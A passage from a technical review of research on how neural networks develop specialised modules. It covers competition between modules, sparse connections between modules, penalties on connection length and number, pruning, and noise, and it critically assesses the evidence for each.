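| (0.5, 0.5); (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The objective favours the first case, in which each image has its own module, over collapse or indecision. It doesn't use the images' labels, so it doesn't determine which images should share a module. The labels have an effect only through the classification error.

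In a refined version, the modules also compete for neurons. Their boundaries are soft, and a module can widen only if others narrow. The change hardly affected accuracy but made the modules more specialised, and Rossigneux and Haroun used this version for most of their experiments.

### Groups of dogs and vehicles

The main test used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. To measure specialisation, Rossigneux and Haroun calculated the mutual information between an image's class and the winning module. This measure is 0 if knowing the class doesn't help predict the module, and its maximum with four modules is 1.39.

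They compared the method with an ordinary network and with a "clustered" one, which concentrates its connections within predefined groups of neurons. The clustered network is based on *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025). That paper found that the clusters were not more specialised by task, although the circuits for individual tasks became smaller.

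| Network | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| Clustered | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| Competing modules | 57.8% | 0.649 |

Competition made the winning module far more informative about the class but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The clustered network had similar accuracy but almost no specialisation, so it is another example of modular wiring without much modular function.

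Classes in the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. The researchers trained separate networks with four and eight modules. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module in the four-module network, 28% also shared one in the eight-module network, compared with 14% expected by chance. If the eight modules had divided each of four equal groups exactly in half, the figure would have been about 48%. The finer groups therefore only partly subdivide the broader ones.

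Another comparison replaced the competition with a learned router and a standard penalty for uneven use of the modules. The two methods had similar accuracy with four modules. With 16, the learned router's accuracy fell to 51.0%, while the competing modules reached 56.8% and were more specialised. Mittal and colleagues had found that routers do worse as the number of modules rises. Competition therefore made this problem milder, at least on this task.

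The method also worked in two other architectures. In ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.9%, and in a small vision transformer it rose or fell by 0.4 points, depending on the layer. In the original network, competition in the first of the three hidden layers after the convolutional ones reduced accuracy by 1.6 or 3.0 points (the paper gives both figures), while competition in the later layers caused little or no loss. Rossigneux and Haroun suggest that early features are still too general to divide without removing computation that many classes need.

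The ablation results are less convincing than the mutual information results. The researchers assigned each class to the module that it used most, then removed one module at a time. In the second hidden layer, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on the removed module's own classes and by 11.4 on the others, a difference of 11.0 points. But the same test on arbitrary blocks of neurons in an ordinary network gave a difference of 10.6. The contrast was clear only in the third layer, at 18.2 points compared with 6.8. The clustered network had a larger difference in the second layer, 21.9 points, but 69 of its 100 classes were assigned to a single module.

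Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version that kept all the modules active but still had the two entropy terms in its objective. These modules also developed preferences for particular classes, but accuracy fell when the researchers left only the preferred module on. The modules could rely on one another during training, so none learned to process its preferred classes alone. A module's preference for certain inputs is therefore weak evidence that it contains everything needed to process them.

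A classification task with 100 labels has no definitive set of parts, so broad categories such as dogs and vehicles are only a plausible approximation of its structure. The researchers also choose the number of modules, and the objective pushes the network to use them equally. That suits ImageNet-100, where every class has a similar number of images. If one part of a task accounted for 90% of the examples, equal use would force several modules to share that part and leave the rarer parts to share the remaining modules. Jacobs and colleagues did not require equal use of their experts, so an expert could go unused when the task did not need it.

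## Limits on neurons and connections between modules

Rossigneux and Haroun got modules to specialise by adding terms to the training objective that favour specialisation. Béna and Goodman kept an ordinary objective and instead limited the neurons and the connections between modules. A module with plenty of neurons can handle several parts of a task, and plenty of connections let it receive everything the other modules compute. If neurons and connections are scarce, the network may have to divide the work among its modules.

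In their 2021 preprint, Béna and Goodman restricted only the connections between modules. They used two modules of 100 neurons each and saw strong specialisation only when very few connections linked them. Their January 2025 paper in *Nature Communications* uses smaller modules and also varies the number of neurons, the relationship between the inputs, and the paths into and out of the modules.

### Two digits and one shared bit

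The network receives images of two handwritten digits, D₁ and D₂, and has to report one of them. The choice depends on σ, the parity of their sum, which is 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd:

T = σD₁ + (1 − σ)D₂.

For 4 and 7 the sum is odd, so the answer is the first digit, 4. For 4 and 8 the sum is even, so the answer is the second digit, 8.

This rule slightly favours the first digit. If the digits are random, the first digit is correct for the half of pairs with an odd sum and for a further tenth in which the two digits are equal. Always reporting the first digit would therefore be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the second. To remove the imbalance, Béna and Goodman also train the networks on the reverse rule.

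The task has two obvious parts, recognising the first digit and recognising the second. If each of two modules receives one image, it can recognise its own digit and needs only the parity of the other digit to determine which of the two to report. Sending the parity takes one bit, while sending the digit itself takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. So the solution that matches the task also needs the least communication.

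Each module is a recurrent layer of n neurons, all connected to one another. Only a fraction p of the n² possible connections between the two modules exists in each direction. The network runs for two to five time steps so that signals have time to cross between modules. In the main experiment, each module has 25 neurons and its own output neurons. The module with the largest output value supplies the network's answer. The training error flows back through that module and reaches the other only through the connections between them.

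With 25 neurons per module, there are 625 possible connections in each direction, and the earlier formula for two equal modules, Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), gives these values:

| Fraction p | Connections in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

Removing nine tenths of the connections between the two modules raises Q from 0 to 0.41. Removing all but one of the remaining 62 adds only 0.09, because Q cannot exceed 0.5.

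### Scoring specialisation

Béna and Goodman use three measures, loosely based on properties that the philosopher Jerry Fodor attributed to modules of the mind:

- Probing: a small extra network learns to name each digit from the activity of one frozen module.
- Ablation: they train a read-out on both modules together, then silence one module and record how much the recognition of each digit suffers.
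- Correlation: they hold one digit fixed, vary the other, and calculate how similar the module's activity remains. A module that specialises in the first digit should respond to 4 and 7 much as it does to 4 and 2.

They rescale each result so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is perfect. For probing the baseline is 10% accuracy, since there are ten digits. The specialisation of one module, F_m, is its score on the first digit minus its score on the second. For the whole network,

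F = |F_A − F_B| / 2.

Suppose a probe of module A predicts the first digit with 91% accuracy and the second with 37%. The rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.3, so F_A is 0.6. If a probe of module B reaches 55% and 91%, its scores are 0.5 and 0.9, and F_B is −0.4. The network's specialisation is then 0.5.

F is 1 only if the modules specialise completely in different digits. It is 0 if both modules represent both digits equally well or if one module handles both digits and the other handles neither, so a low score doesn't show which problem occurred.

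Even an ideal network would score below 1 on the probing measure once its modules had exchanged parities. Knowing a digit's parity narrows it down to five possibilities, so a probe could guess it correctly 20% of the time. This is a rescaled score of 0.11, which reduces the network's specialisation to about 0.89. If each module recognises its own digit, a score well below 0.89 suggests that the modules exchange more than they need to.

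### Little specialisation until the modules are almost separate

Specialisation was still weak when Q was above 0.4. It rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum, and all three measures showed the same trend. In the 2021 preprint, two of the three measures rose even later, staying low until Q exceeded 0.49.

The rise is sharp partly because of how Q is defined. For small p, Q is roughly 0.5 − p, so all the networks with between 1 and 62 connections in each direction fall within the last 0.09 of the scale. The relationship looks clearer when Béna and Goodman plot specialisation against p on a logarithmic scale. In that plot, specialisation falls as the connections become denser, and the number of connections can be read directly.

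The main finding doesn't depend on the choice of scale. With about 60 connections in each direction, the modules mixed information about the two digits, although one bit would have been enough. Training doesn't penalize this, because the error is the same whether a network sends a whole digit across or only its parity.

The networks with the sparsest connections specialised most but performed worst. With 25 neurons per module and a single connection in each direction, accuracy was only about 60%, which Béna and Goodman describe as slightly above chance. A network that recognised both digits perfectly, ignored parity and always reported the favoured digit would do equally well. One connection could in principle carry the parity bit, but the trained networks evidently made little use of it.

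Networks with the fewest connections between modules provide weaker evidence, because a module that receives one image and almost nothing from the other module has no way to represent the other digit, so it specialises almost automatically. Networks with a few more connections are more informative, since they have enough to solve the task but too few to pass all the information between modules. Accuracy rose steadily with p, so the designer has to trade some specialisation for accuracy.

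### Which shortage matters

When each module receives its own image, the number of connections between the modules has the largest effect, because information about the other digit can reach a module only through those connections. This is also a reason to count connections instead of relying on Q. When p is 0.01, Q is 0.49 for modules of any size, but modules of 25 neurons have about 6 connections in each direction, while modules of 100 neurons have 100, which can carry much more information.

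Giving each module its own image in itself strongly encourages specialisation, because the designers have already divided the input to match the task. Jarvis and colleagues did the same when they removed the position markers from one module's input. Having few connections between modules then preserves the division the designers made.

Giving both images to both modules is a better test of scarcity, because the wiring no longer assigns a digit to each module. Limiting the connections has less effect in this setup, since each module already has all the information. Béna and Goodman found much less specialisation in these networks, though still some. Module size mattered most here, and specialisation emerged when the modules became too small for either to recognise both digits alone. With larger modules, dividing the task has no benefit because one module can do all of it.

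The effect is smaller, but it supports the scarcity hypothesis more directly than the results with separate images do, because the network had to learn the division during training. It also fits Wu and Gu's finding that more tasks led to more modularity when network size was limited. Scarcity depends on the task, so even a large network may be too small for everything it has to learn.

Csordás and colleagues had found what looks like the opposite effect, since their networks shared more weights between tasks when free weights ran out. The two results are compatible if scarcity mainly removes duplicated work. Two modules that each recognise both digits would then end up with one digit each, while a network with two adders would keep one and use it for both sums.

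By this standard the specialised digit network still contains a duplicate, because both modules separately learn to recognise handwritten digits. The modules match the task if it is divided by input, but not if digit recognition is treated as one reusable operation. Béna and Goodman did not test reuse, and they note that networks with specialised modules don't always recombine them to solve new problems.

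### Correlated digits

Specialisation depends on the data as well as on neurons and connections. In real data, features tend to occur together. Horses often appear on green backgrounds and cars on grey ones, so the background provides some information about the object. Béna and Goodman imitated this by raising the correlation between the two digits, which made equal pairs more common, and found that high correlation prevented specialisation.

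In the extreme case, the two digits would always be equal, so their sum would always be even and either digit would be the right answer. Neither module would need information from the other, and a probe that could name one digit could name both. The task would no longer have two parts for the modules to match. Correlation is only one way the available combinations of inputs can affect specialisation, but it is enough to show that limits on neurons and connections cannot create a division that the data do not support.

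When Béna and Goodman replaced the digits with handwritten letters and drew each module's letters from a different set, the modules specialised more. Learning one set helps less with the other, and recognising both takes more capacity. They expect the same of a network that combines sight and sound, whose inputs differ even more.

### Outputs and bottlenecks

Specialisation also depended on how the modules produced the answer. It was lower when each module had its own output neurons and the larger output value determined the answer than when both modules fed a shared set of output neurons. Separate outputs often led one module to supply nearly all the answers while the other only passed it information, a division of labour the designers had not planned. This happened more in networks with more connections between the modules.

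A module that always answers needs the identity of both digits, not just the parity of one, so its activity reveals both and it counts as unspecialised. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that answering and informing could be seen as two specialised roles. Their measures do not detect these roles, so the network may have divided the task in a way they did not test for.

With a common output, neither module has to produce both digits. Specialisation was then generally higher and required less extreme limits. The sharp rise near the maximum of Q therefore comes from a design that is relatively unfavourable to specialisation, and the exact threshold should not be assumed to hold for other networks.

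The 2021 preprint's five-neuron bottleneck, between the modules and the output, also raised specialisation. Béna and Goodman suggest that the bottleneck makes a module do more of the recognition by limiting the information that reaches the output layer. If the output neurons received all of a module's activity, they could do much of the recognition themselves, and the module would not need to specialise.

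*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021) had already proposed a narrow channel between modules as a way to coordinate them and improve generalisation. It borrows from global workspace theory in cognitive neuroscience and has specialist modules communicate through a shared workspace with limited capacity. Active modules write to the workspace, and the network broadcasts its contents to all modules. Béna and Goodman's results suggest that limiting what modules can exchange may also help to keep them specialised.

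### Specialisation during a single calculation

The activity of a recurrent network changes from one time step to the next, so its specialisation can change too. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation at each time step in networks with separate inputs, a common output, and 1 to 100 connections between modules.

When the images stayed the same throughout, specialisation depended mainly on when the modules communicated. In networks with many connections, it dropped as soon as communication began and then stayed level. Béna and Goodman's explanation is that all the information about a fixed image is available from the start, so exchanges after the first add little.

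To test this, they added noise by blending each image with a fresh mixture of other images at every step. Each step then offered some new evidence about the digit, so continued communication was useful. In densely connected networks, specialisation kept falling over time, especially with more noise.

In another experiment, each digit appeared at a random moment, after a period of pure noise. Neither module was specialised before the first digit appeared. Both modules then began to specialise in that digit, including the one whose own digit had not yet appeared. Once both digits were visible, each module favoured its own for a while before specialisation declined again. With more connections between them, the modules shifted toward the other digit faster.

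A researcher who measured specialisation only at the final step might therefore conclude that the modules had never specialised, even if each had recognised its own digit before they communicated. Béna and Goodman conclude that researchers should not treat specialisation as a fixed property of a module.

The changing scores show how information spreads through the network, but they don't necessarily show that the modules change jobs. The weights stay the same at every step of a calculation, while the information in each module's activity changes. If module B receives the first digit from module A, a probe can identify that digit from B's activity, even though B did not recognise it.

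### How far the result extends

These experiments used two small modules, and almost all of them used one kind of task. The researchers fixed the boundary between the modules in advance, so they could have missed specialised groups of neurons that crossed it. They also note that such a simple setting may prevent forms of specialisation that would emerge in larger networks with more tasks. The thresholds for neurons and connections are specific to this setting, but a single clear counterexample is enough to show that modular wiring does not guarantee specialised modules.

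Rossigneux and Haroun tested a related idea on ImageNet-100 by making their modules compete for neurons as well as for inputs. With four modules, this raised the mutual information between an image's class and the winning module from 0.409 to 0.638. With eight modules it rose from 0.730 to 0.891, and with sixteen from 1.150 to 1.297.

That suggests competition for neurons can strengthen specialisation in a less artificial task. But the layer had 512 neurons in both versions, so neurons were no scarcer overall. The soft boundaries between the modules may also account for some of the gain. Both versions included the entropy terms that reward specialisation, so the comparison doesn't show what limiting neurons would achieve without those terms.

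Cutting connections also helps some tasks more than others. Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026) studied networks whose neurons exchange brief pulses in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*. One group of neurons received the input, and each possible action had its own group. They compared networks with 5% of the possible connections between groups to networks with none, apart from those leading out of the input group. They also tested a learning rule that discourages activity from leaving a group.

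Complete separation helped most on Acrobot, where the network must swing up a two-jointed arm. On LunarLander, where it lands a simulated spacecraft, all three arrangements performed about equally well. Because Ramavarapu and colleagues assigned the groups' roles beforehand and measured rewards rather than specialisation, their results can help show whether separate modules are useful, but not whether scarcity produces them.

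Training can also limit what modules share without relying on sparse connections. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* uses a training objective that directly penalises information shared between two groups of neurons. The groups became more distinct in their activity than in their wiring, and the difference in activity appeared earlier in training. This supports the idea that connections matter mainly because they carry information. A network can keep a fair number of connections and still specialise if something else limits the information they carry, though this study, too, used only two predefined groups and simple tasks.

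Béna and Goodman set the number of connections by hand. A designer who doesn't know how a task divides has no obvious way to choose which connections to remove. This is one reason to select connections through training, as *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) does.

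## Penalties on the number and length of connections

One way to select connections through training is to penalize each one, so that a connection tends to survive only if it improves the network's answers enough to outweigh its penalty. Connections in the brain have similar drawbacks, because nerve fibres take up space, use energy and delay signals. Neuroscientists have long suspected that this is one reason brains have modules. The best-known tests of the idea come from simulated evolution, in which networks change by random mutation and the better ones are copied more often.

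### Changing goals and costly connections

Kashtan and Alon proposed a different explanation in 2005. When they evolved logic circuits and small neural networks toward a fixed goal, no modules formed, and even networks that started out modular soon lost their modules. Modules did appear when the goal kept changing but its sub-goals stayed the same. For example, a network might first have to report whether A and B are both present, and later whether at least one of them is. It needs detectors for A and B throughout, and only has to change how it combines them. Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012), in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, point out that random changes of goal did not have this effect.

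Kashtan and Alon suggested that shared sub-goals lead the population toward a region of possible networks where good solutions to all the goals lie close together, and that the networks in this region seem to be modular. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, found the same pattern in a linear model simple enough to solve exactly. The model penalized the squared size of the weights, yet a constant goal still led to non-modular solutions, so not every penalty on weights produces modules.

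Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalized connections. Their networks received eight pixels from a simulated retina, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the task was to detect whether both sides contained an object. A network could process each side separately and combine the two results at the end, but it did not have to.

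The researchers ran 50 trials in which they selected networks for performance alone and 50 in which they also selected for low connection cost. The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with each hidden neuron placed where it made that sum smallest. Cost influenced selection only a quarter of the time, so performance took priority.

| Result after 25,000 generations | Performance only | Performance and cost |
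|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with one neuron that solves the left side perfectly and one that solves the right | 0% | 39% |

Clune and colleagues searched for good networks at every combination of connection penalty and modularity and found perfect ones at almost all of them, which explains why selection for performance alone did not favour modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest penalties were modular. The penalty also improved performance, perhaps because it favoured networks with fewer weights to adjust, making perfect solutions easier to find. Without the penalty, making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one produced neither sparser nor more modular networks.

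The modular networks also adapted faster. When the goal changed from an object on both sides to an object on either side, networks evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to become perfect again, compared with 65 for networks evolved without one.

The left-hand pixels sat next to one another, so a penalty on connection length might by itself have separated the network into left and right modules. Clune and colleagues tested this by shuffling the positions of the inputs, and the median modularity score Q was still 0.35. Penalizing the number of connections, regardless of length, gave similar results.

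In a further control task, the network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which requires information from all of them and has no left and right parts. The connection penalty raised Q here too, though not as far. Penalizing connections therefore makes wiring more modular whether or not the task has parts, so a high Q is weak evidence that the modules match the task's structure. The separation of left and right inputs is better evidence, but it was absent from 44% of the trials with the penalty.

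The two explanations are compatible. Clune and colleagues got the most modular networks by combining a penalty on connections with changing goals. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018) found that in simulated gene networks, sparseness amplified the modularity that other mechanisms produced, and random disturbances to a network's starting state could do the same.

### A price on length during gradient descent

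In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections* (1992), Jacobs and Jordan tried favouring short connections in trained networks. According to Clune and colleagues, this made the networks more modular, but a later study failed to reproduce the effect with other learning algorithms.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, revived the idea under the name Brain-Inspired Modular Training. They give every neuron a position, with the layers stacked in rows, and add the cost of the connections to the training error:

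L = L_task + λ Σ d|w|, where d = A|x − x′| + y.

Here w is the weight of a connection, x and x′ are the horizontal positions of the neurons at its two ends, and y is the gap between layers. λ scales the whole penalty, and A sets how much horizontal distance adds to it. With λ = 1, A = 2 and y = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 between two neurons directly above one another has a penalty of 0.05. The same weight between neurons at opposite edges of a network one unit wide has a penalty of 1.05, which is 21 times as large. If A is 0, distance has no effect, and the formula becomes an ordinary L1 penalty, proportional to the absolute size of each weight.

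Gradient descent can weaken a long connection, but it cannot easily move a neuron. Suppose a useful neuron is at the left edge and the neurons it connects to are at the right. Transferring its function to a neuron on the right would mean weakening one set of weights while building up another, and the error might rise along the way. The method therefore swaps the positions of neurons directly. Every 200 training steps, it picks the neurons in each layer with the largest total weights and searches for the swap that would reduce the penalty the most. Both neurons keep their connections, so the swap lowers the penalty without changing what the network computes.

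On small problems, a drawing of the network shows the results clearly. When one output depended on two inputs and another output on the other two, the network split into two parallel parts. In a similar comparison, an L1 penalty alone removed many connections but did not separate the network into modules. When three outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², one layer contained three active neurons, one for each square, so the network computed each square once and used it in every output that needed it.

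This is a weaker kind of reuse than a shared adder, because one result feeds several outputs but the network still squares each of the three inputs separately.

The penalty made performance somewhat worse. For the two independent outputs, the error rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. For the shared squares, it rose almost eightfold, but only to 0.000085. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

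Some of the modules would have been hard to predict. For a network that had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, the drawing showed three separate branches. Removing any one branch reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement to voting, because all three branches contribute to the same answer. The network was clearly modular, but its modules did not correspond to successive steps of the calculation or to different kinds of input.

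### Moving modules is not the same as making them

Liu, Khona and colleagues (*Growing Brains*, 2023) applied the method to recurrent networks that learned the 20 tasks of Yang and colleagues. They placed 400 neurons on a square grid and grouped them by how strongly they responded in each task. With the length penalty, neurons in the same group ended up near one another, and the trained network looked like a map of brain regions.

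To test this impression, they counted isolated neurons, which have no member of their own group among their eight neighbours. Networks trained with the length penalty had significantly fewer isolated neurons than random rearrangements of the same neurons. Networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty were indistinguishable from random rearrangements.

But networks trained on these tasks form functional groups without any penalty, as Yang's group had found. The length penalty's only clear effect on the groups was on their location. Swapping can gather a scattered group in one place without changing what any neuron computes, and Q would stay the same because it doesn't depend on the neurons' positions. The map therefore makes specialised neurons easier to find, but it is not evidence that the penalty made them more specialised. On the 20 tasks, with the neurons in a square grid, the length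 penalty gave a better compromise between error and sparsity than L1. With the neurons in a line, or with a harder set of 84 tasks, the two penalties did about equally well.

Other experiments do show that penalising length changes the wiring itself. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) reports that Q rose during training whether or not the penalty depended on connection length, but rose further when it did. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) trained networks of spiking neurons to recognise spoken digits and let the neurons' positions change during training. Q kept rising as they strengthened a penalty that increased with connection length, but peaked at a weaker penalty when length did not count. Stronger penalties also lowered accuracy.

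One practical hope is that modular networks will be easier to analyze part by part. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits. An automatic search looked for the few neurons that detect circles, for example by comparing the network's activity on an 8 with its activity on a 3. A second search looked for the neurons that detect straight lines.

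For circles, the neurons found in the network with the length penalty and swapping reproduced the full network's output best, with an average discrepancy of 1.27, compared with 2.34 for L1 alone and 8.94 for no penalty. For straight lines, L1 alone was almost as good, at 1.38 compared with 1.33, which is well within the margin of error. Most of the benefit over an ordinary network therefore came from sparsity rather than the layout. The search was less than 3% faster than in the network without a penalty, while swapping raised the memory needed for training by about half and made training much slower.

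### Pruning a network until its parts separate

A stricter penalty is to remove every connection that a network doesn't need. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) removed unneeded neurons as well as connections, then looked for modules in what remained. They worked mainly with Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, because they could draw the correct hierarchy of steps for these functions beforehand.

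The researchers first showed that ordinary training does not produce modules that match the task. They trained networks on one function in which two outputs depended only on the first two inputs and the other two only on the last two. To measure the link between an input and an output, they multiplied the absolute weights along each connecting path and added up the products. The unnecessary links were significantly weaker than the necessary ones in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three, even though every network gave the right answers and training included a mild penalty on squared weights.

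Since the answers were right, the unnecessary signals must have been too weak to change them or must have cancelled out. A sum of absolute products does not show such cancellation. The deeper networks may therefore still have kept the two halves functionally separate.

Pruning starts with the neurons. For each one, the method multiplies its activity by the slope of the error with respect to that activity, which estimates how much the error would change if the activity were set to zero. It deletes the neurons with the lowest scores, retrains the network and repeats. If retraining doesn't restore the original accuracy, the method undoes the last deletion and tries a smaller one. When it can't delete even one neuron without a lasting loss of accuracy, it starts removing the weakest connections in the same way.

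The order of pruning matters. Removing only connections separated independent inputs but did not recover an intermediate step that many outputs shared. One such step needed three densely connected neurons, but the pruned networks spread it over more. Patil and colleagues suspect that the early rounds of pruning remove some connections from every neuron, leaving none with enough to carry out a step that needs dense connections.

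To find modules in the pruned network, the researchers group neurons in the same layer that lead to the same later neurons. They then join two groups in neighbouring layers if most connections from the earlier group go to the later one, and most connections into the later group come from the earlier one. Unlike weight masks, this method requires no list of sub-tasks.

On a network that received images of two digits and had to name both, the method found two completely separate modules, one for each image, in 33 of 36 trials. Unlike Béna and Goodman, the researchers had not set the boundary between the modules beforehand.

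The method recovered the structure of more complicated tasks less reliably. If the network had fewer layers than the task had levels, the method merged steps that should have been distinct. For one function with five levels, shallower networks still revealed the separate inputs but combined the intermediate step with the outputs. The hierarchy the method finds therefore depends partly on the depth the designer chose.

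It also failed more often when two sub-functions shared many of their inputs, and when few outputs used a shared step. The second failure occurs because pruning favors networks with fewer connections, and a shared step saves connections only if enough outputs use it. Otherwise, the network with the fewest connections may not follow the researchers' diagram at all.

In a harder task with digits, the network had to turn two images into binary numbers and compute three Boolean functions of those numbers. Patil and colleagues usually recovered the three output modules and, with deeper networks, the two input modules as well. The middle layers rarely separated, although the networks reached 98% accuracy.

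### Five rules in one network

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) returns to a plain L1 penalty, with no positions and no swapping. The network receives two numbers a and b, each written as seven binary digits, and computes five rules at once:

a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b).

Each rule has its own seven outputs for the last seven binary digits of its answer. Between input and output are three hidden layers of 300 neurons, which all the rules share. The training objective is

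L = average error over the five rules + (l/5) Σ (average |w| in each table of weights),

where l is the strength of the penalty on the scale that the researchers use for their comparisons.

After training, they silence each of the 194,700 weights in turn and measure how much each rule's output changes on average:

S = average of ‖f(x) − f₋w(x)‖².

Here f(x) is the rule's output and f₋w(x) is the same output with the weight w removed. For every rule, the researchers select the quarter of weights in each table with the largest effect, excluding any with practically no effect. Keeping only these weights gives a smaller network that should still perform that rule. With the penalty on, the smaller network usually did perform the rule, and it performed the other rules less well. This result also held for logical rules, arithmetic on images of digits, and a small transformer.

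To measure specialisation, Shi and colleagues calculate how each weight's importance is divided among the rules. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares, the weight's score is

z = (Σ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5),

and the score M for a table is the average of z, with more important weights counting for more. A weight that matters to one rule only scores 1, and one that matters equally to all five scores 0. An even division between two rules gives 0.375, and a division of 95% to 5% gives 0.88.

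For weights in the deepest of the three hidden layers, the median M was 0.277 without a penalty, so a typical weight was less selective than one that serves two rules equally. The median rose to 0.481 at penalty strength 1 and 0.883 at strength 5, then levelled off (0.874 at strength 10). The weights took time to specialise. At strength 5, the median M was 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the data and reached 0.883 only after 5,000.

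The first layer stayed weakly specialised at every penalty strength. All the rules read the same fourteen inputs, so they can share early results, and the penalty discourages computing the same thing twice. The penalty favours specialisation near the output, where each rule has its own output neurons. Once it leaves a neuron in the last hidden layer connected to only one rule's outputs, every weight leading into that neuron can serve only that rule. Csordás and colleagues also found that sharing depended heavily on whether operations had the same inputs and outputs.

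### Which penalty, and how strong?

Shi and colleagues also changed the form of the penalty while keeping its strength at 5. Penalising the square root of each weight's size worked about as well as L1. An L2 penalty, which penalises the square, did much worse. With L2, far more weights were selected, and they performed their own rules less accurately and were less specialised in the deeper layers.

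The slope of each penalty explains much of the difference. L1 pushes a weight toward zero with the same force however small the weight is, so useless weights disappear, while the force of L2 shrinks with the weight, so many weak connections remain. The next section explains why the L2 penalty is also unaffected by how a network arranges its modules.

The comparison is not quite fair, because at the same strength L2 penalizes small weights less than L1 does. A weight of 0.05 adds 0.05 to the L1 penalty but only 0.0025 to the L2 penalty. A stronger L2 penalty might have narrowed the gap, although it would still not have pushed weights to zero.

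### Putting the pieces together again

If the selected weights really perform separate operations, it should be possible to combine them in a new way. Shi and colleagues tried this with the fifth rule, which can be computed by two routes:

a(a + b) = (a + b) × a = a² + ab.

For the first route, they ran the network with only its addition weights, rounded the output to zeros and ones, and fed that output and *a* into a copy with only its multiplication weights. For *a* = 5 and *b* = 9, the first copy should produce 14 and the second 70. The second route adds the outputs of the squaring and multiplication copies. Neither route involved retraining, and at strengths 5 and 10 both were at least as accurate as the full network on the fifth rule.

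This is one of the few direct demonstrations that modules found after training can work in a new arrangement, but it has three limitations. First, the researchers did the routing themselves, which networks with duplicated adders had failed to learn to do. Second, the full network had already learned the combined rule, so the experiment did not produce a new ability. The related rule b(a + b), which Shi and colleagues defined but left out of this training, would have been a harder test. Third, recombination also worked without a penalty, though with many more weights, so it does not depend on the specialisation that the penalty produced.

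The accuracy figures also look better than they are, because they count correct binary digits and random guessing would get half of those right. The least accurate full network in this experiment got 78.2% of the digits right for the fifth rule, so guessing would have reached 64% of its accuracy.

### Groups found with the rules in hand

Shi and colleagues used the five rules to train the outputs, select the weights and test the selection. Their procedure would return a group of weights for any labelled set of outputs. If they had sorted the 35 outputs by the position of the binary digit, they would have obtained seven groups instead of five. Finding a group for each rule is therefore not evidence that the network is divided by rule.

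The effect of the penalty is better evidence, since the same procedure found highly selective weights at strength 5 and unselective ones at strength 0. Calculating M for other groupings of the outputs would show whether the division matches the rules more closely than it matches those groupings.

The scoring probably exaggerates the division. A weight that just misses the top quarter for a rule gets an importance of zero for that rule in M. The researchers also used the same examples to select the weights and to test them. In a related experiment, they made one rule count five times as much as the others during training. When that rule was multiplication or a(a + b), each group's accuracy on its own rule, relative to the full network, exceeded its average on the other rules by only 0.16 to 0.19. When that rule was a² or b², the difference was much smaller.

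Shi and colleagues support their interpretation with a proof that an L1 penalty can identify exactly the features each task needs. The proof assumes a linear model in which the necessary features are sufficiently distinct from the unnecessary ones. Strongly correlated features violate that condition, and in Béna and Goodman's experiments correlated digits also prevented specialisation. The proof extends to a real network only where a linear approximation describes the network well, and it does not show that training will find the features each task needs.

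A stronger test would be to group the weights without reference to the rules and only then compare the groups with the rules. Patil and colleagues' method does this, but it works poorly when sub-functions share inputs, and three of these five rules depend on both a and b.

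## Penalties on neural activity, and noise

A penalty on weights applies to a connection whether or not it carries a signal. Researchers have also tried penalising neurons' activity or adding random noise to it. Both have counterparts in the brain, where firing uses energy and a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies.

Early evidence that noise can produce modules comes from simulated evolution. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023), in *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, evolved Boolean networks, whose nodes have the value 0 or 1 and update according to small truth tables. At each step, every node had about a 1% chance of flipping to the wrong value. When the task was a single simple function such as AND, over 80% of the evolved networks made errors less often than their individual nodes did, mostly by spreading the answer redundantly over many nodes.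 When the task combined several simple functions, the networks tended to become modular. McCourt and colleagues explain that redundancy also protects a network from harmful mutations, so it can undergo more changes without losing what works. Gradient descent doesn't use random mutations, so noise would have to produce modules in a different way there.

### Noise that grows with activity

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete added noise to networks trained by gradient descent. Their task has four inputs and four outputs. Each output is a different, randomly generated nonlinear function of one input, yᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ), and each input varies independently between −2 and 2. The network has three fully connected hidden layers of 32 neurons each. It could solve the task without modules by mixing the inputs in the early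 layers and separating them at the end.

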